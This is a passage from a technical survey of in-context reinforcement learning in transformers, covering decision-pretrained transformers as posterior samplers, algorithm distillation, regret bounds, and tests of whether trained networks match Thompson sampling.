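Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, replace exact fit with an error bound. The bound grows with the capacity of the network and with a ratio that measures how far the algorithm that collected the contexts differs from the expert that supplied the labels. Wang and colleagues point out that this ratio can grow exponentially with the number of rounds, in which case the bound guarantees nothing useful. But Lin and colleagues also prove that transformers can efficiently approximate Thompson sampling in linear bandits. The architecture can therefore represent the required behaviour, but it is uncertain whether training finds it. Chen and colleagues found that trained DPTs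 consistently depart from that behaviour.

### What the theorem implies for regret

Once the two algorithms are equivalent, any regret guarantee for posterior sampling also covers the idealised network. Lee and colleagues derive two.

For MDPs with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with average rewards between 0 and 1 and training contexts that sample states and actions uniformly, expected regret is at most of order

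$$C\,H^{3/2}\,S\sqrt{AK},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Everything except $C$ comes from the 2013 analysis by Osband and colleagues. The number $C$ limits how much more common any task can be in testing than in training. If some kind of task makes up 1% of the training distribution and 10% of the test distribution, $C$ must be at least 10. If it never occurs in training, no finite $C$ exists and the guarantee disappears. The success of the DPT on held-out goals in Dark Room is therefore generalisation that this result does not cover.

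The other guarantee concerns linear bandits in which each arm has $d$ features. If the test tasks have the same distribution as the training tasks, expected regret after $K$ pulls is at most of order $d\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors. The evidence that the network can do better than a Thompson sampler that ignores the features comes from the experiment with ten arms. The network's regret bound is lower than the sampler's, but both are upper limits, so comparing them does not prove that the network must do better.

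The bound applies even though nobody gives the network the features. Every task in the training distribution has the linear structure, so tasks without it have zero posterior probability.

### Squared and absolute errors

The derivation depends on the cross-entropy loss. When an action is a number, such as a price or a quantity of stock, a designer may instead train the network to output a single number and penalise its distance from the label. Wang and colleagues work out the ideal predictor for three losses:

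| Loss | What the ideal predictor does |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Gives each action its posterior probability of being best, so sampling gives posterior sampling |
| Squared error | Chooses the posterior mean of the best action |
| Absolute error | Chooses the posterior median of the best action |

Suppose the best price is 10 with probability 0.3 and 20 with probability 0.7. A network that samples from this distribution charges 10 30% of the time and 20 otherwise. The mean is 17, which is not the best price in either case, and the median is 20. Neither is random, so a network trained to output one of them may stop exploring even if the labels stay the same. In the two-arm bandit, with safe coded as 0 and risky as 1, the median is 0, and the network would play safe forever, as it would under greedy choice.

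Wang and colleagues construct a pricing problem in which an ideal predictor that uses the posterior mean never learns. A seller faces one of two markets, each with probability 1/2. At price $a$, average demand is $2 - a$ in one market and $0.8 - 0.2a$ in the other, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best prices are 1 and 2 respectively, so the posterior mean is 1.5. At that price, average demand is 0.5 in both markets. Sales therefore provide no information about which market the seller faces, the posterior stays at 1/2, and the predictor chooses 1.5 in every later period. It loses 0.25 per period in the first market and 0.05 in the second, so regret grows linearly in both.

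A seller who sampled from the posterior would charge either 1 or 2. At each of those prices, average demand differs by 0.4 between the two markets. This is modest relative to the noise, but enough for the seller to become about 95% sure which market it is in after roughly 40 periods.

Wang and colleagues also give a linear-bandit version, which is a less natural illustration because the failure depends on the choice of labels. The action is a pair of numbers, each between −1 and 1, and the reward depends on only one of them, but the player doesn't know which. The labels are (1, 0) in one task and (0, 1) in the other. The ideal predictor averages them and plays (0.5, 0.5) forever, losing half the available reward. A player could avoid this loss without exploring by choosing (1, 1), which is optimal in both tasks. The pricing problem has no action that is optimal in every task.

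These examples are consistent with another result from Wang and colleagues, that regret in the pricing problem is at most a constant times the squared error of the predicted price. The ideal predictor's squared error is 0.25 in every period. No predictor can do better with the same evidence, but the error never falls because the prices it sets keep it from getting better evidence. In ordinary prediction, the data would keep coming whatever the predictor guessed.

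*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) offers experimental support for the wider point that networks with the same evidence can use it differently. It compares a transformer trained on final outcomes with one trained on a reward for each step. A linear readout recovered the posterior from both models' internal states with similarly small errors, but the models made opposite decisions in cases that separate long-range planning from looking one step ahead. The model trained on final outcomes responded to opportunities to continue, and the other responded much less.

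### Noise as accidental exploration

The ideal predictor's regret can grow linearly, but the networks in the experiments of Wang and colleagues never showed this. They attribute the difference to trained networks being only approximately ideal, with errors that serve as exploration. In the pricing problem, any price other than 1.5 makes the two markets distinguishable. Once the evidence favours one of them, the posterior mean moves towards the right price, and later sales become more informative.

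They put this into a bound. Suppose there are $k$ possible tasks. Let $\Delta_{\text{exploit}}$ be the most reward per round that the network loses by deviating from the ideal predictor, and let $\Delta_{\text{explore}}$ be the least information per round that its actions provide for telling the true task from any other. Then, leaving out logarithmic factors in $T$, regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order

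$$\Delta_{\text{exploit}}\,T + \frac{\log k}{\Delta_{\text{explore}}}.$$

In the paper's example, the reward is linear in the action and the errors are random and average zero. The errors therefore don't change the average reward, so the first term is zero, and the network still learns which task it faces.

This case is favourable. Revenue in the pricing problem curves downward on both sides of the best price, so errors in either direction lose money. If the errors never shrink, the first term grows with $T$ and regret can still be linear. Small errors also provide information slowly. Random variation in the price with a standard deviation of 0.1 would at first provide about one twenty-fifth as much information per period as sampling between 1 and 2. A trained network's error is also a fixed function of its context, whereas the illustration assumes fresh, independent noise in each round.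 Wang and colleagues call the conditions a stylised model. They also mention a more dependable remedy, choosing a random action in a small share of rounds.

Exploring through errors differs from posterior sampling, although short tests may not distinguish them. A posterior sampler chooses each action with the probability that it is best given the evidence, so it stops trying an action once the evidence rules it out. Errors need not depend on what remains uncertain. A network that explores through errors could even explore less after better training, because it would follow the posterior mean more closely.

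Wang and colleagues compared trained networks with the exact rules in problems with only four possible tasks. In a bandit with 20 arms, the network had lower regret after 100 rounds than exact posterior sampling, mainly because it chose better in the early rounds. In a linear bandit, the network had lower regret than the posterior mean, which converged more slowly on the best action. They conclude that the networks were greedier than posterior sampling but explored more than the posterior mean. Posterior sampling explores more than it needs to in problems this easy, so a network can outperform it. However, the result also means that the trained networks did not follow the ideal rule for their loss.

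### Has anything unexpected emerged?

Lee and colleagues call the DPT's exploration emergent and stress that nobody trained it to explore. A sceptic can answer that the behaviour follows from the loss in a few lines of algebra that predate the DPT.

Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, start from a set of experts, each designed for one environment, and look for the single agent that deviates least from the right expert when the environment is unknown. This agent mixes the experts, weighted by the posterior, and samples its actions from the mixture. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Controller for Undiscounted Markov Decision Processes* (2010) applies the rule to MDPs and notes that it implicitly trades off exploration and exploitation. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, published four years before the DPT, describes how to train a neural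 network this way. The network learns to predict an expert's actions under a cross-entropy loss, and the trained agent is a Thompson sampler. The network's own actions generate the training contexts, which avoids the mismatch in the DPT's training.

The sceptic is right that theory predicted the behaviour, but there was no guarantee that an ordinary transformer, trained on a finite amount of data collected by other means, would come close enough to the theory to perform well. Lee and colleagues added evidence that it does.

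Exploration could be called "emergent" because no single label contains it, but the uncertainty that leads to it is present in the training set as a whole. In the two-arm example, each label names the best arm with certainty. Across the many tasks that share the same context, however, 30% of the labels name one arm and 70% name the other, and cross-entropy trains the network to reproduce those proportions. If every task with an empty context had the same label, the ideal network would begin with no uncertainty and would not explore.

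The sceptic's account is also incomplete, because the loss alone does not determine the behaviour. Exploration also depends on the distribution of tasks and on how actions are chosen from the network's output. With the same training data and the same lowest possible loss, a network explores if its actions are sampled, but always plays safe if it takes the most probable action. Someone who checked every label in the training set would find the best action each time, but could not tell whether the trained system would gamble in 30% of first rounds or in none.

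## Imitating the learning histories of other algorithms

Algorithm distillation (AD) appeared eight months before the DPT. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer on the learning histories of reinforcement-learning algorithms, from early episodes, when they performed poorly, to late ones, when they performed well. Unlike the DPT's labels, the actions in these histories include exploration, mistakes and gradual improvement, so we would expect a network trained to predict them to explore. The trained network also improved on tasks absent from its training, and it needed far less experience to do so than the algorithms it had imitated, a speed that plain copying would not produce.

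### Predicting what a learner does next

The method has two stages. First, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, the *source*, learns each of many tasks from scratch, and a program saves every observation, action and reward in order. The result for one task is a *learning history*. Then a transformer reads stretches of these histories and learns to predict the source's next action. Gradient descent minimises the average of

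$$-\log M_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, D_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the action the source took at step $t$, $s_t$ is what it observed just before, and $D_t$ is the earlier part of the history that fits in the network's window. The DPT's loss has the same form, with the best action $a^*$ in place of $a_t$.

The window has to span several episodes. The source's policy hardly changes within a single episode, so a network given just one episode can only learn to copy that policy. Over several episodes the source improves, so to predict its actions accurately the network has to infer how well the source is currently doing and what a slightly better version would do next. At test time the network works online, as the DPT does, except that the oldest transitions drop out once the window is full.

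Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what an ideal AD network would do. It gives action $a$ the probability

$$\sum_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\,P_{\text{source}}(a \mid D, \tau),$$

which averages the source's behaviour over the possible tasks $\tau$, weighted by the posterior. Ma and colleagues call this posterior sampling, since the ideal DPT has the same formula with the optimal policy in place of the source. The name can mislead. A source such as UCB doesn't know the task either, and chooses from the record alone. Its action probabilities given $D$ are then the same for every $\tau$, so the sum reduces to $P_{\text{source}}(a \mid D)$. The ideal network is an exact copy of the source, which explores when the source would and learns at the same rate.

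The average over tasks matters only if the source's choices depended on something outside the network's window, such as earlier episodes. The network then has to infer that missing information.

### Bandits, grids and a water maze

Laskin and colleagues first tested AD on a ten-armed bandit with 100 pulls, using UCB as the source algorithm. In training, the rewards favoured odd-numbered arms 95% of the time. In one test, they favoured even-numbered arms just as strongly, and AD performed almost as well as UCB. RL², the recurrent network trained directly to maximise reward, learned well only when the test tasks resembled the training tasks.

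The formula predicts this. UCB prefers odd arms only as far as their payouts justify it, so its records contain no further preference to copy. An ideal DPT trained on the same bandits would start with a prior in favour of odd arms, which would help it on similar tasks and slow it down on the reversed ones.

The other experiments required the agent to find something hidden:

- Dark Room was a 9-by-9 version of the grid that Lee and colleagues later used, with episodes of 20 steps. A harder version had a 17-by-17 grid and gave the reward only once.
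- Key-to-Door used a 9-by-9 grid with an invisible key and an invisible door. The agent received 1 for finding the key and another 1 for then reaching the door, and had 50 steps to do both.
- Watermaze was a three-dimensional pool with a hidden platform. The agent saw only images of 72 by 96 pixels. The platform could be anywhere, so the number of possible tasks was infinite.

The source algorithms were A3C for the grid tasks and DQN for Watermaze, both standard in deep reinforcement learning. Each ran many copies of the agent, called *actors*, in parallel. Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories for the grid tasks and 4,000 for Watermaze.

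AD improved with experience in every environment. On the grids it reached the same final reward as RL², which had trained for a billion steps, and on Watermaze it came within 13%. Key-to-Door was the best of the grids for testing AD on new tasks. The key and the door can each be on any of 81 squares, which makes 6,561 tasks, and training covered fewer than 2,000 of them. AD was close to optimal on the test tasks, most of which it had not seen in training.

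Laskin and colleagues needed *label smoothing* for the hard version of Dark Room. It takes some of the label's weight off the recorded action and spreads it over all the actions. With their setting of 0.2 and five possible actions, an ideal network would give every action at least a 4% chance at every step. Some of the exploration in this environment may have come from the smoothing rather than the source algorithm.

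### Experts, windows and the number of tasks

To test whether the network needed training data that showed learning, Laskin and colleagues trained another on expert behaviour only. This control, *expert distillation*, used the same architecture and the same long windows. In both versions of Dark Room and in Watermaze, its performance stayed flat or got worse over time. It improved slightly in Key-to-Door, where the agent starts each episode at a random square and sometimes lands near the key. Experts go straight to the goal, so their records gave the network no examples of how to search for a goal in an unknown location.

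In another Dark Room comparison, Laskin and colleagues filled both networks' contexts with episodes from some stage of a source's training, ranging from nearly random to nearly expert, and then let the networks continue. The expert-distilled network improved a little and then stayed near the level of the episodes it had been given. AD kept improving until it was optimal or nearly so, and it got there sooner when the episodes were better.

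They also varied the size of the window. Signs of learning first appeared when it held about one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four. Even a one-episode window helps because, at the start of a new episode, it still contains most of the previous one.

The number of training tasks mattered just as much. In Key-to-Door, networks trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not learn new ones in context. Those trained on 37, 75 or 151 tasks learned slightly over the course of 300 episodes. Networks trained on 1,212 or 2,424 tasks, 18% and 37% of all possible tasks, performed best. Run and Ding connect AD with wider evidence that the training data can shift a model between memorising, identifying which system it faces, and genuinely learning in context.

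### Why the copy learned faster than the original

Laskin and colleagues report that AD is more data-efficient than its source, meaning it needs fewer steps in a new task to reach a given reward. This needs an explanation if the ideal network is an exact copy of the source, and they provide most of one.

The first part is the parallel actors. A3C ran 100 actors on each grid task, all contributing to the same policy. Suppose that policy becomes good after each actor has played 1,000 episodes. The source has then used 100,000 episodes, but each actor's record shows the same improvement over only 1,000. AD trains on these records separately, so a network that copied one perfectly would appear 100 times as efficient as the source, even though each actor had benefited from the experience of the other 99.

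To show that AD can also be faster than a source with a single actor, Laskin and colleagues ran A3C with one actor on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each, then kept only every tenth episode. In the resulting 200-episode histories, the player improved ten times as fast as A3C had. AD trained on these histories learned much faster than A3C, but it was imitating the faster improvement in the edited labels, so the experiment is not evidence that the network discovered a better learning rule by itself.

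Still, the network has to match the faster schedule in a new task with a tenth of the experience, because it doesn't have the nine discarded episodes there either. It can do this because the source algorithm wastes so much of its experience. Son, Lee and Kim (2025) explain in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* that many reinforcement-learning algorithms change their policy gradually, and some deliberately prevent abrupt changes. Such an algorithm may find the key and still need many updates before it goes there reliably. A network that can look up the key's position in its context doesn't need those repeated updates.

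Thinning the histories probably also helps by letting each context window cover more of the learning process. A window of four episodes covers 0.2% of a 2,000-episode history, which may be too little to show noticeable improvement. The same window covers 2% of the thinned history. However, *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) reports that in-context learning becomes unstable when the histories are too sparse.

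Without such edits, distilled networks tend to keep the source algorithm's faults. Son and colleagues found that they inherit its slow updates and repeat its poor actions until new information takes effect. To address this, they trained the same network to predict rewards and next observations too, and used those predictions to plan ahead. These predictions don't inherit the slowness, because how an environment responds to an action doesn't depend on how slowly the source learned. Networks that planned this way did better than plain AD.

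A weak source algorithm also limits how well a model that imitates it can perform. In the Key-to-Door experiments of Ma and colleagues, the source was PPO, which did poorly, and so did AD. The DPT earned more reward because its labels were based on the actual locations of the key and door.

The efficiency claim also leaves out the data used for training. Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024), in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, estimate that the single-actor experiment used as many as 204.8 million transitions before the network was given its first test task. A3C learned each task from scratch. So AD is faster on a new task after long training on similar ones, which is useful if there are many such tasks to learn but not worthwhile for a single one.

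### The case for a simple rule

Some readers doubted from the start that the network acquires a general method of learning, as the term "algorithm distillation" (AD) suggests. Levoso Fernández, in the research proposal *Algorithm Distillation Interpretability*, names Sam Marks as one of them. Marks suspected that AD explores by imitating an incompetent learner whenever it hasn't identified a good action.

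The sceptical case is easiest to see in Dark Room. Its 81 tasks differ only in the position of the goal, and one reward reveals that position for good. An agent could therefore do very well with this rule:

1. If the context contains a reward, go to the square where it came.
2. Otherwise, wander about as an untrained agent would.

The rule involves no estimates of value, no weighing of exploration against exploitation and no general-purpose planning. It would be useful only for returning to a fixed place in a familiar grid. With this rule, a window of a few episodes is enough because a single successful episode contains everything the agent needs. In a large environment with random outcomes, an agent would have to collect evidence over many episodes, and most of that evidence would drop out of the window.

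The failure of expert distillation is consistent with this reading. Experts succeed in every episode, so a network trained on their data gets no examples of how to act differently after a failure. It may keep going to a goal from training whether or not it gets a reward. AD's histories include failures, and a network can learn the two-part rule from them. The control therefore shows that the data must contain failures as well as successes, but not that the network learned a general algorithm.

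The smooth learning curves do not help much either, because Laskin and colleagues averaged 100 runs for each curve. If every run jumped from failure to success on finding the goal, and the jumps came at different times, the average would still rise gradually. The experiment with partly trained policies is harder to reconcile with the simplest version of the rule, under which a context with several successes should make the agent near-optimal immediately. A sceptic can add that the network also matches its competence to the level shown in the context. This is plausible for a network trained to predict a learner at every stage, but each such addition makes the rule look more like an algorithm for improvement.

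Sceptics would take success on a different kind of task as strong evidence for a general algorithm. For example, a network trained only on Dark Room might learn in context to collect keys and open boxes. Laskin and colleagues did not test this. They trained a separate network for each environment, so even Key-to-Door shows only that AD can handle new combinations of a familiar kind.

### Results the rule does not explain

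Key-to-Door at least requires a longer rule. The agent has to remember two places and visit them in the right order from a random starting point, and its observations do not show whether it has the key. In Watermaze, the rule "go back to where the reward was" is simple, but following it is hard because the agent has to recognise the place from images and find a route to it. Both results still fit the idea that the network identifies its task and then does what that task requires.

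Bandits are a better test, because a single reward is usually weak evidence of which arm is best. Ma and colleagues used noisy bandits like those of Lee and colleagues, where repeating the last rewarded arm would do very badly. AD networks trained on UCB's histories matched its performance over 100 pulls, so they must have somehow combined many noisy results.

The same study shows that this ability depends heavily on the window. Ma and colleagues interrupted the bandit after 50 pulls with a series of irrelevant steps, then let it continue for another 50 pulls. A network with a short window lost its earlier results and had to explore again, so its exploration depended on the evidence in the window rather than on how long it had been playing. A network with a longer window could handle interruptions of 50 steps, the length used in training, but did much worse at 100 and 200. UCB would not have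 been affected, so some of what this network learned was evidently specific to the layout of its training histories. Ma and colleagues addressed this by adding a second transformer that compresses old experience into a small memory, and this version matched UCB at the longer interruptions.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* compares networks directly with the three algorithms they imitate: UCB, Q-learning and an exact Bayesian planner. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state and adjusts the estimates after every step. The study measures how closely each network matches its algorithm in both action probabilities and rewards. All three networks match closely, but the copy of Q-learning deteriorates most on longer tasks. One likely reason is that UCB needs only counts and totals, which a network can add up in any order, while every Q-learning update builds on the one before.

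Close agreement doesn't show how the network computes its answer. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) could examine the computation because they used a much simpler network, with one layer and linear attention. They worked out by hand which weights would make it carry out SARSA, an algorithm related to Q-learning. They then trained the network on 5,000 random MDPs with nine states and four actions, and the trained weights matched the hand-built ones almost perfectly. On 100 new MDPs, the network followed SARSA closely for long periods. It also matched SARSA on a cliff-walking task, a kind of task it had never seen.

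This comes close to the evidence the sceptics asked for, but the network had a much easier task than AD does. Its labels were the updated value estimates, whereas an AD network's labels are only actions, and it has to infer what produced them. The network also received the current estimates as input, and a separate program turned the new estimates into actions. The experiment shows that training can make a transformer implement a general learning rule. It gives no reason to assume that AD learns such a rule in Dark Room, where a much simpler one would predict actions equally well.

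### Learning histories without a learner

Some later experiments used artificial learning histories instead of distilling a real learning algorithm. For their tasks with images, Zisman and colleagues wrote a program that chose the right action and added random noise to its choices. They reduced the noise over time, so the record looked like the history of a learning agent. Networks trained on these histories learned in context on new tasks. *Vintix* (2025) extends the technique to continuous actions.

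Such a network cannot have copied the source's method of learning, because the source had the answer from the start. The average over tasks in Ma and colleagues' formula matters here because the source's choices depend on the task. The ideal network therefore has to infer the task from its context and mix the corresponding expert actions, with some noise added, which makes it a close relative of the DPT. The recorded actions also depend on information that the agent won't have when it acts for itself.

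Zisman and colleagues found further support for the importance of recognition. They built a lookup mechanism into the transformer that finds earlier points in the context with the same observations and passes on what came next. With only 100 training tasks in Key-to-Door, plain AD did not generalise to new tasks, but the version with the lookup came close to optimal. It used 7.5 million transitions, 27 times fewer than their estimate for the original experiment. The two experiments had different sources, so the comparison between versions trained on the same data is more reliable. That comparison suggests that much of the difficulty in these grids is learning to find the relevant past experience.

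A transformer can also use relevant experience without replaying it. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) examined the inside of a DPT trained on small grids and branching mazes. Each test task represented locations with unfamiliar random codes, so the network could not rely on remembered positions. In the grids, it performed almost perfectly after a single reward in its context, much as the sceptical rule would. But after seeing only a roundabout route to the goal, it took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choice. The shortcuts often passed through places it had never visited, so it had inferred how the locations fitted together. Fang and Rajan found that the network stored partial calculations alongside its memories of each step and used them to choose actions. They found neither Q-learning's gradual value updates nor a standard search through possible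 futures.

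## Tests of whether trained models are posterior samplers

In theory, a DPT that fits its training distribution exactly behaves as a posterior sampler, but real DPTs are small networks trained on finite data. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested them for two properties that a posterior sampler must have, whatever its prior. The networks failed almost every test, so they are not exact posterior samplers. The tests don't show how far the networks are from exact posterior sampling or whether the difference affects their choices much.

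### Two properties of a posterior sampler

*Sufficient-statistic invariance* means that contexts with the same summary statistics must produce the same action probabilities. When rewards are 0 or 1, these statistics are the number of pulls and the total reward for each arm. For example, if arm 2 gives rewards 1, 0, 1 in one context and 0, 1, 1 in another, both sequences have probability $\theta^2(1-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the arm's success rate, so Bayes' rule gives the same posterior.

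The same summary is enough when the rewards have Gaussian noise of a known size $\sigma$. Write $N_a$ for the number of pulls of arm $a$, $S_a$ for their total reward and $\mu_a$ for the arm's unknown average payout. The probability of the context is then proportional to

$$\exp\left\{\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_a\left(\mu_a S_a - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_a^2 N_a\right)\right\}.$$

The individual rewards matter only through the totals, so rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 from an arm are the same evidence as two rewards of 0.5.

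The *martingale property* requires that when a model generates its own continuation of a context, its action probabilities at the end equal its present ones on average. In the bandit with a safe arm and a risky arm, an exact posterior sampler starts by choosing the risky arm with probability 0.30. It gives a risky pull a $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$ chance of success. A success would raise the probability of choosing the risky arm to 0.79, and a failure would lower it to 0.045. The average is $0.34 \times 0.79 + 0.66 \times 0.045$, which is 0.30 again. A safe pull leaves the probability unchanged. If the average were 0.40 instead, the model's own predictions would imply that 0.30 was too low.

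### Bandits, changed contexts and simulated futures

Chen and colleagues used three kinds of bandit: five arms with Gaussian rewards, five arms with rewards of 0 or 1 (Bernoulli bandits), and ten arms with a linear structure. Their networks were the same size as those of Lee and colleagues.

For each invariance test, they took one context from each of 5,000 new tasks and altered it without changing the summary statistics. *Sorting* puts the pulls in ascending order of reward. *Reward replacement* keeps the actions but replaces each arm's rewards with their average plus random noise, adjusted so that the total stays the same. Reward replacement is impossible when rewards must be 0 or 1, so they used only sorting for the Bernoulli bandits. The network failed if its average probability for any arm differed significantly between the original and altered contexts.

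The DPT does not predict rewards, which the martingale test requires, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that do. DPT′ learns to predict the best action together with its reward. GDPT learns from records of Thompson sampling and predicts the next action and reward, so it resembles an AD network with reward prediction added. Chen and colleagues adapted the test from work on language models. It starts from a fixed context and averages over 5,000 continuations that the model generates.

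| Model | Invariance tests failed | Martingale tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | 56 of 56 | Not possible |
| DPT′ | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

A model failed a test if the p-value was below 0.05. The largest p-value in any invariance test was about 0.0002, and many were below $10^{-100}$. GDPT's two passes, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094, were both in Bernoulli bandits with contexts it had gathered itself. Five more of the 15 tests in that group had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, so the evidence against GDPT is weakest there.

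To test whether sensitivity to order explained the failures, Chen and colleagues rebuilt the DPT and DPT′ so that the order of the context could not affect the output, and retested them on Gaussian bandits. The networks still failed every reward-replacement test, and the rebuilt DPT′ also failed every martingale test.

### What the failures establish

The altered contexts are very unlike the training data. Rewards from 500 random pulls are almost never in ascending order. The replacement noise was uniform between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation was about 0.58, compared with 0.3 for rewards in training. A correct posterior sampler that was uncertain about the size of the noise would respond to this wider spread. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the invariance test assumes a particular form for the model's implicit beliefs about rewards. Their definition of a posterior sampler covers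 every possible context, so a single failure shows that a network does not meet it. But a network could fail on these strange contexts and still be close to posterior sampling on ordinary ones.

The martingale results for DPT′ have a more basic problem, because even a perfectly trained DPT′ would fail the test. In the two-arm example, it would choose the risky arm with probability 0.30, as it should. But its training rewards came only from best arms, so after choosing the risky arm it would predict success with probability 0.9 instead of 0.34. Adding these optimistic results to the context would raise the average probability of a risky pull from 0.30 to about 0.43. GDPT doesn't have this flaw, since its training rewards came from whichever arms Thompson sampling pulled, so its 78 failures are better evidence. However, Chen and colleagues used only one starting context for each kind of bandit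 and each mode of use.

The invariance test can also miss errors. In the Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits, the five arms are interchangeable across tasks. Suppose a network gave too much weight to recent rewards, equally for every arm. Sorting would raise its probability for arm 1 in some contexts and lower it in others, and the changes would cancel over many tasks. The failures in these bandits therefore mean that altering the context consistently shifted probability towards particular arms. The test does not measure errors that treat all arms alike, which could be larger.

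A tiny p-value also does not imply a large error. With 5,000 contexts, a p-value of $10^{-300}$ requires an average shift of only about half a standard deviation in some combination of the arms' probabilities. If the standard deviation of the shifts across contexts is one percentage point, an average shift of half a point is enough.

A better measure of size is the *total variation distance* between the network's action probabilities $p_a$ and those of Thompson sampling, $q_a$:

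$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p_a-q_a|.$$

A distance of 0.1 means that a tenth of the probability is on different actions. Chen and colleagues found that this distance stayed above zero even where performance was nearly identical. In Gaussian bandits with a fixed record, DPT′ chose arms almost as good as Thompson sampling's, but with different probabilities. These records were unaltered and came from the same kind of random play as DPT′'s training data, so unfamiliar input cannot explain the difference.

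If average payouts lie between 0 and 1, a small total variation distance guarantees a small difference in expected reward on the next pull, but a small difference in reward doesn't guarantee a small distance. For example, if two arms pay 0.70 and 0.69 on average, an algorithm that always takes the better arm is 0.5 away in total variation from one that chooses between the arms by a fair coin toss, yet the second earns only 0.005 less per pull on average. Matching regret curves are therefore weak evidence that two algorithms are the same, particularly when several arms are nearly as good as the best.

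### Errors that persist

Small errors can still matter over a long run, because a sampler's errors affect the evidence it collects. In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) simulated a bandit whose arms paid 0.6 and 0.5 on average, with a prior that strongly favoured the worse arm. They compared exact Thompson sampling with two distorted versions. One sampled from a posterior 4.5 times too wide and kept trying the worse arm after the evidence favoured the better one. The other sampled from a posterior less than a third of the correct width, so it mostly stuck with the worse arm and learned little about the better one. Both had more regret than the exact version over 100 rounds.

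Regret can grow linearly however small the error in approximating the posterior is, if that error never shrinks. Occasional random pulls can fix some cases of too little exploration, but they can't fix a sampler that keeps choosing bad arms regardless of the evidence. *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (2020) shows that if the total variation error after $n$ pulls is as large as $n^{-\alpha}$, regret over $T$ pulls can grow as fast as $T^{1-\alpha}$. For example, an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ allows regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

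These are worst cases, with errors constructed to make performance worse. *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) stresses that they do not describe average behaviour. It shows that regret can grow more slowly than $T$ if the relative entropy between the true and approximate posteriors is bounded in both directions. Roughly, the approximation must not assign too little probability to what is likely under the true posterior, or too much to what is unlikely.

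The tests of trained DPTs are too short to show which case applies. Suppose a network always gives 1% of its probability to an arm whose mean reward is 0.5 below the best arm's. This adds 500 to its regret over 100,000 pulls, but only 2.5 over 500 pulls, which would be easy to miss on a graph.

### What the training approximates

The approximation theory of Lin and colleagues covers both AD and the DPT. As the training data grow, a sufficiently flexible network approaches the labeller's average behaviour given the context, which is the source algorithm in AD and Thompson sampling in the DPT. The theory also covers labels estimated from the complete record instead of computed from the task, with an extra error term for how far the estimates are from the posterior.

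Their main result limits the difference in total reward between the trained network and this target. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the difference over $T$ rounds is at most

$$c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}T/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training records, $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many different algorithms the network could represent, $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best of them, and $c$ is a constant. More data shrinks the first term in the brackets but does not affect the second.

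The *distribution ratio* $\mathcal{R}$ compares the target algorithm with the one that gathered the contexts. For a DPT it is

$$\mathcal{R}=\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P_{\text{Thompson}}(a_t\mid D_{t-1},s_t)}{P_{\text{context}}(a_t\mid D_{t-1},s_t)}\right],$$

averaged over runs of Thompson sampling. In AD the two algorithms are the same, so $\mathcal{R}=1$. For a DPT, suppose the contexts came from pulling five arms uniformly at random, and Thompson sampling has settled on one arm. Each further pull then multiplies the ratio by nearly 5, and ten pulls multiply it by almost ten million. Since the bound depends on $\mathcal{R}/n$, keeping it constant would take almost ten million times as many training records. This is the exponential growth that Wang and colleagues criticise.

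Less data is needed when the contexts resemble those that Thompson sampling produces. Lee and colleagues' random contexts probably resembled these more than contexts from uniform play would have, because some consisted almost entirely of pulls of one arm.

A network can perform well even if the bound is large, but a small bound would not guarantee that gradient descent finds the right network, because the result assumes that training finds the best-fitting weights. The transformer that Lin and colleagues construct to imitate Thompson sampling also needs a number of layers that grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, whereas the networks in the bandit tests had four layers for as many as 500 pulls. Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* that their own construction also shows only what a transformer can represent, not what training will find. They train transformers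 to estimate the long-run value of each action instead of predicting a label. Their guarantee does not require the actions in the training data to be good, but it weakens when the data rarely contain the situations and actions that matter.

Some training targets avoid the distribution ratio. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) trains a model to predict each arm's rewards. To choose an action, the algorithm has the model fill in all the rewards that it has not observed, then takes the arm with the highest total. With $K$ arms, rewards between 0 and 1, and an excess prediction loss of $\varepsilon$ on each arm's reward sequence, the average regret per round is at most

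$$\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{2T}}+\sqrt{\frac{K\varepsilon}{2}}.$$

With five arms and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the second term is 0.05. It does not shrink as $T$ grows, because a model that wrongly rules out an arm may never collect the data that would correct the mistake. The bound averages over the true distribution of tasks and assumes that outcomes for different arms are independent. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to problems where each decision comes with its own information, such as the features of a user who will see a news article.

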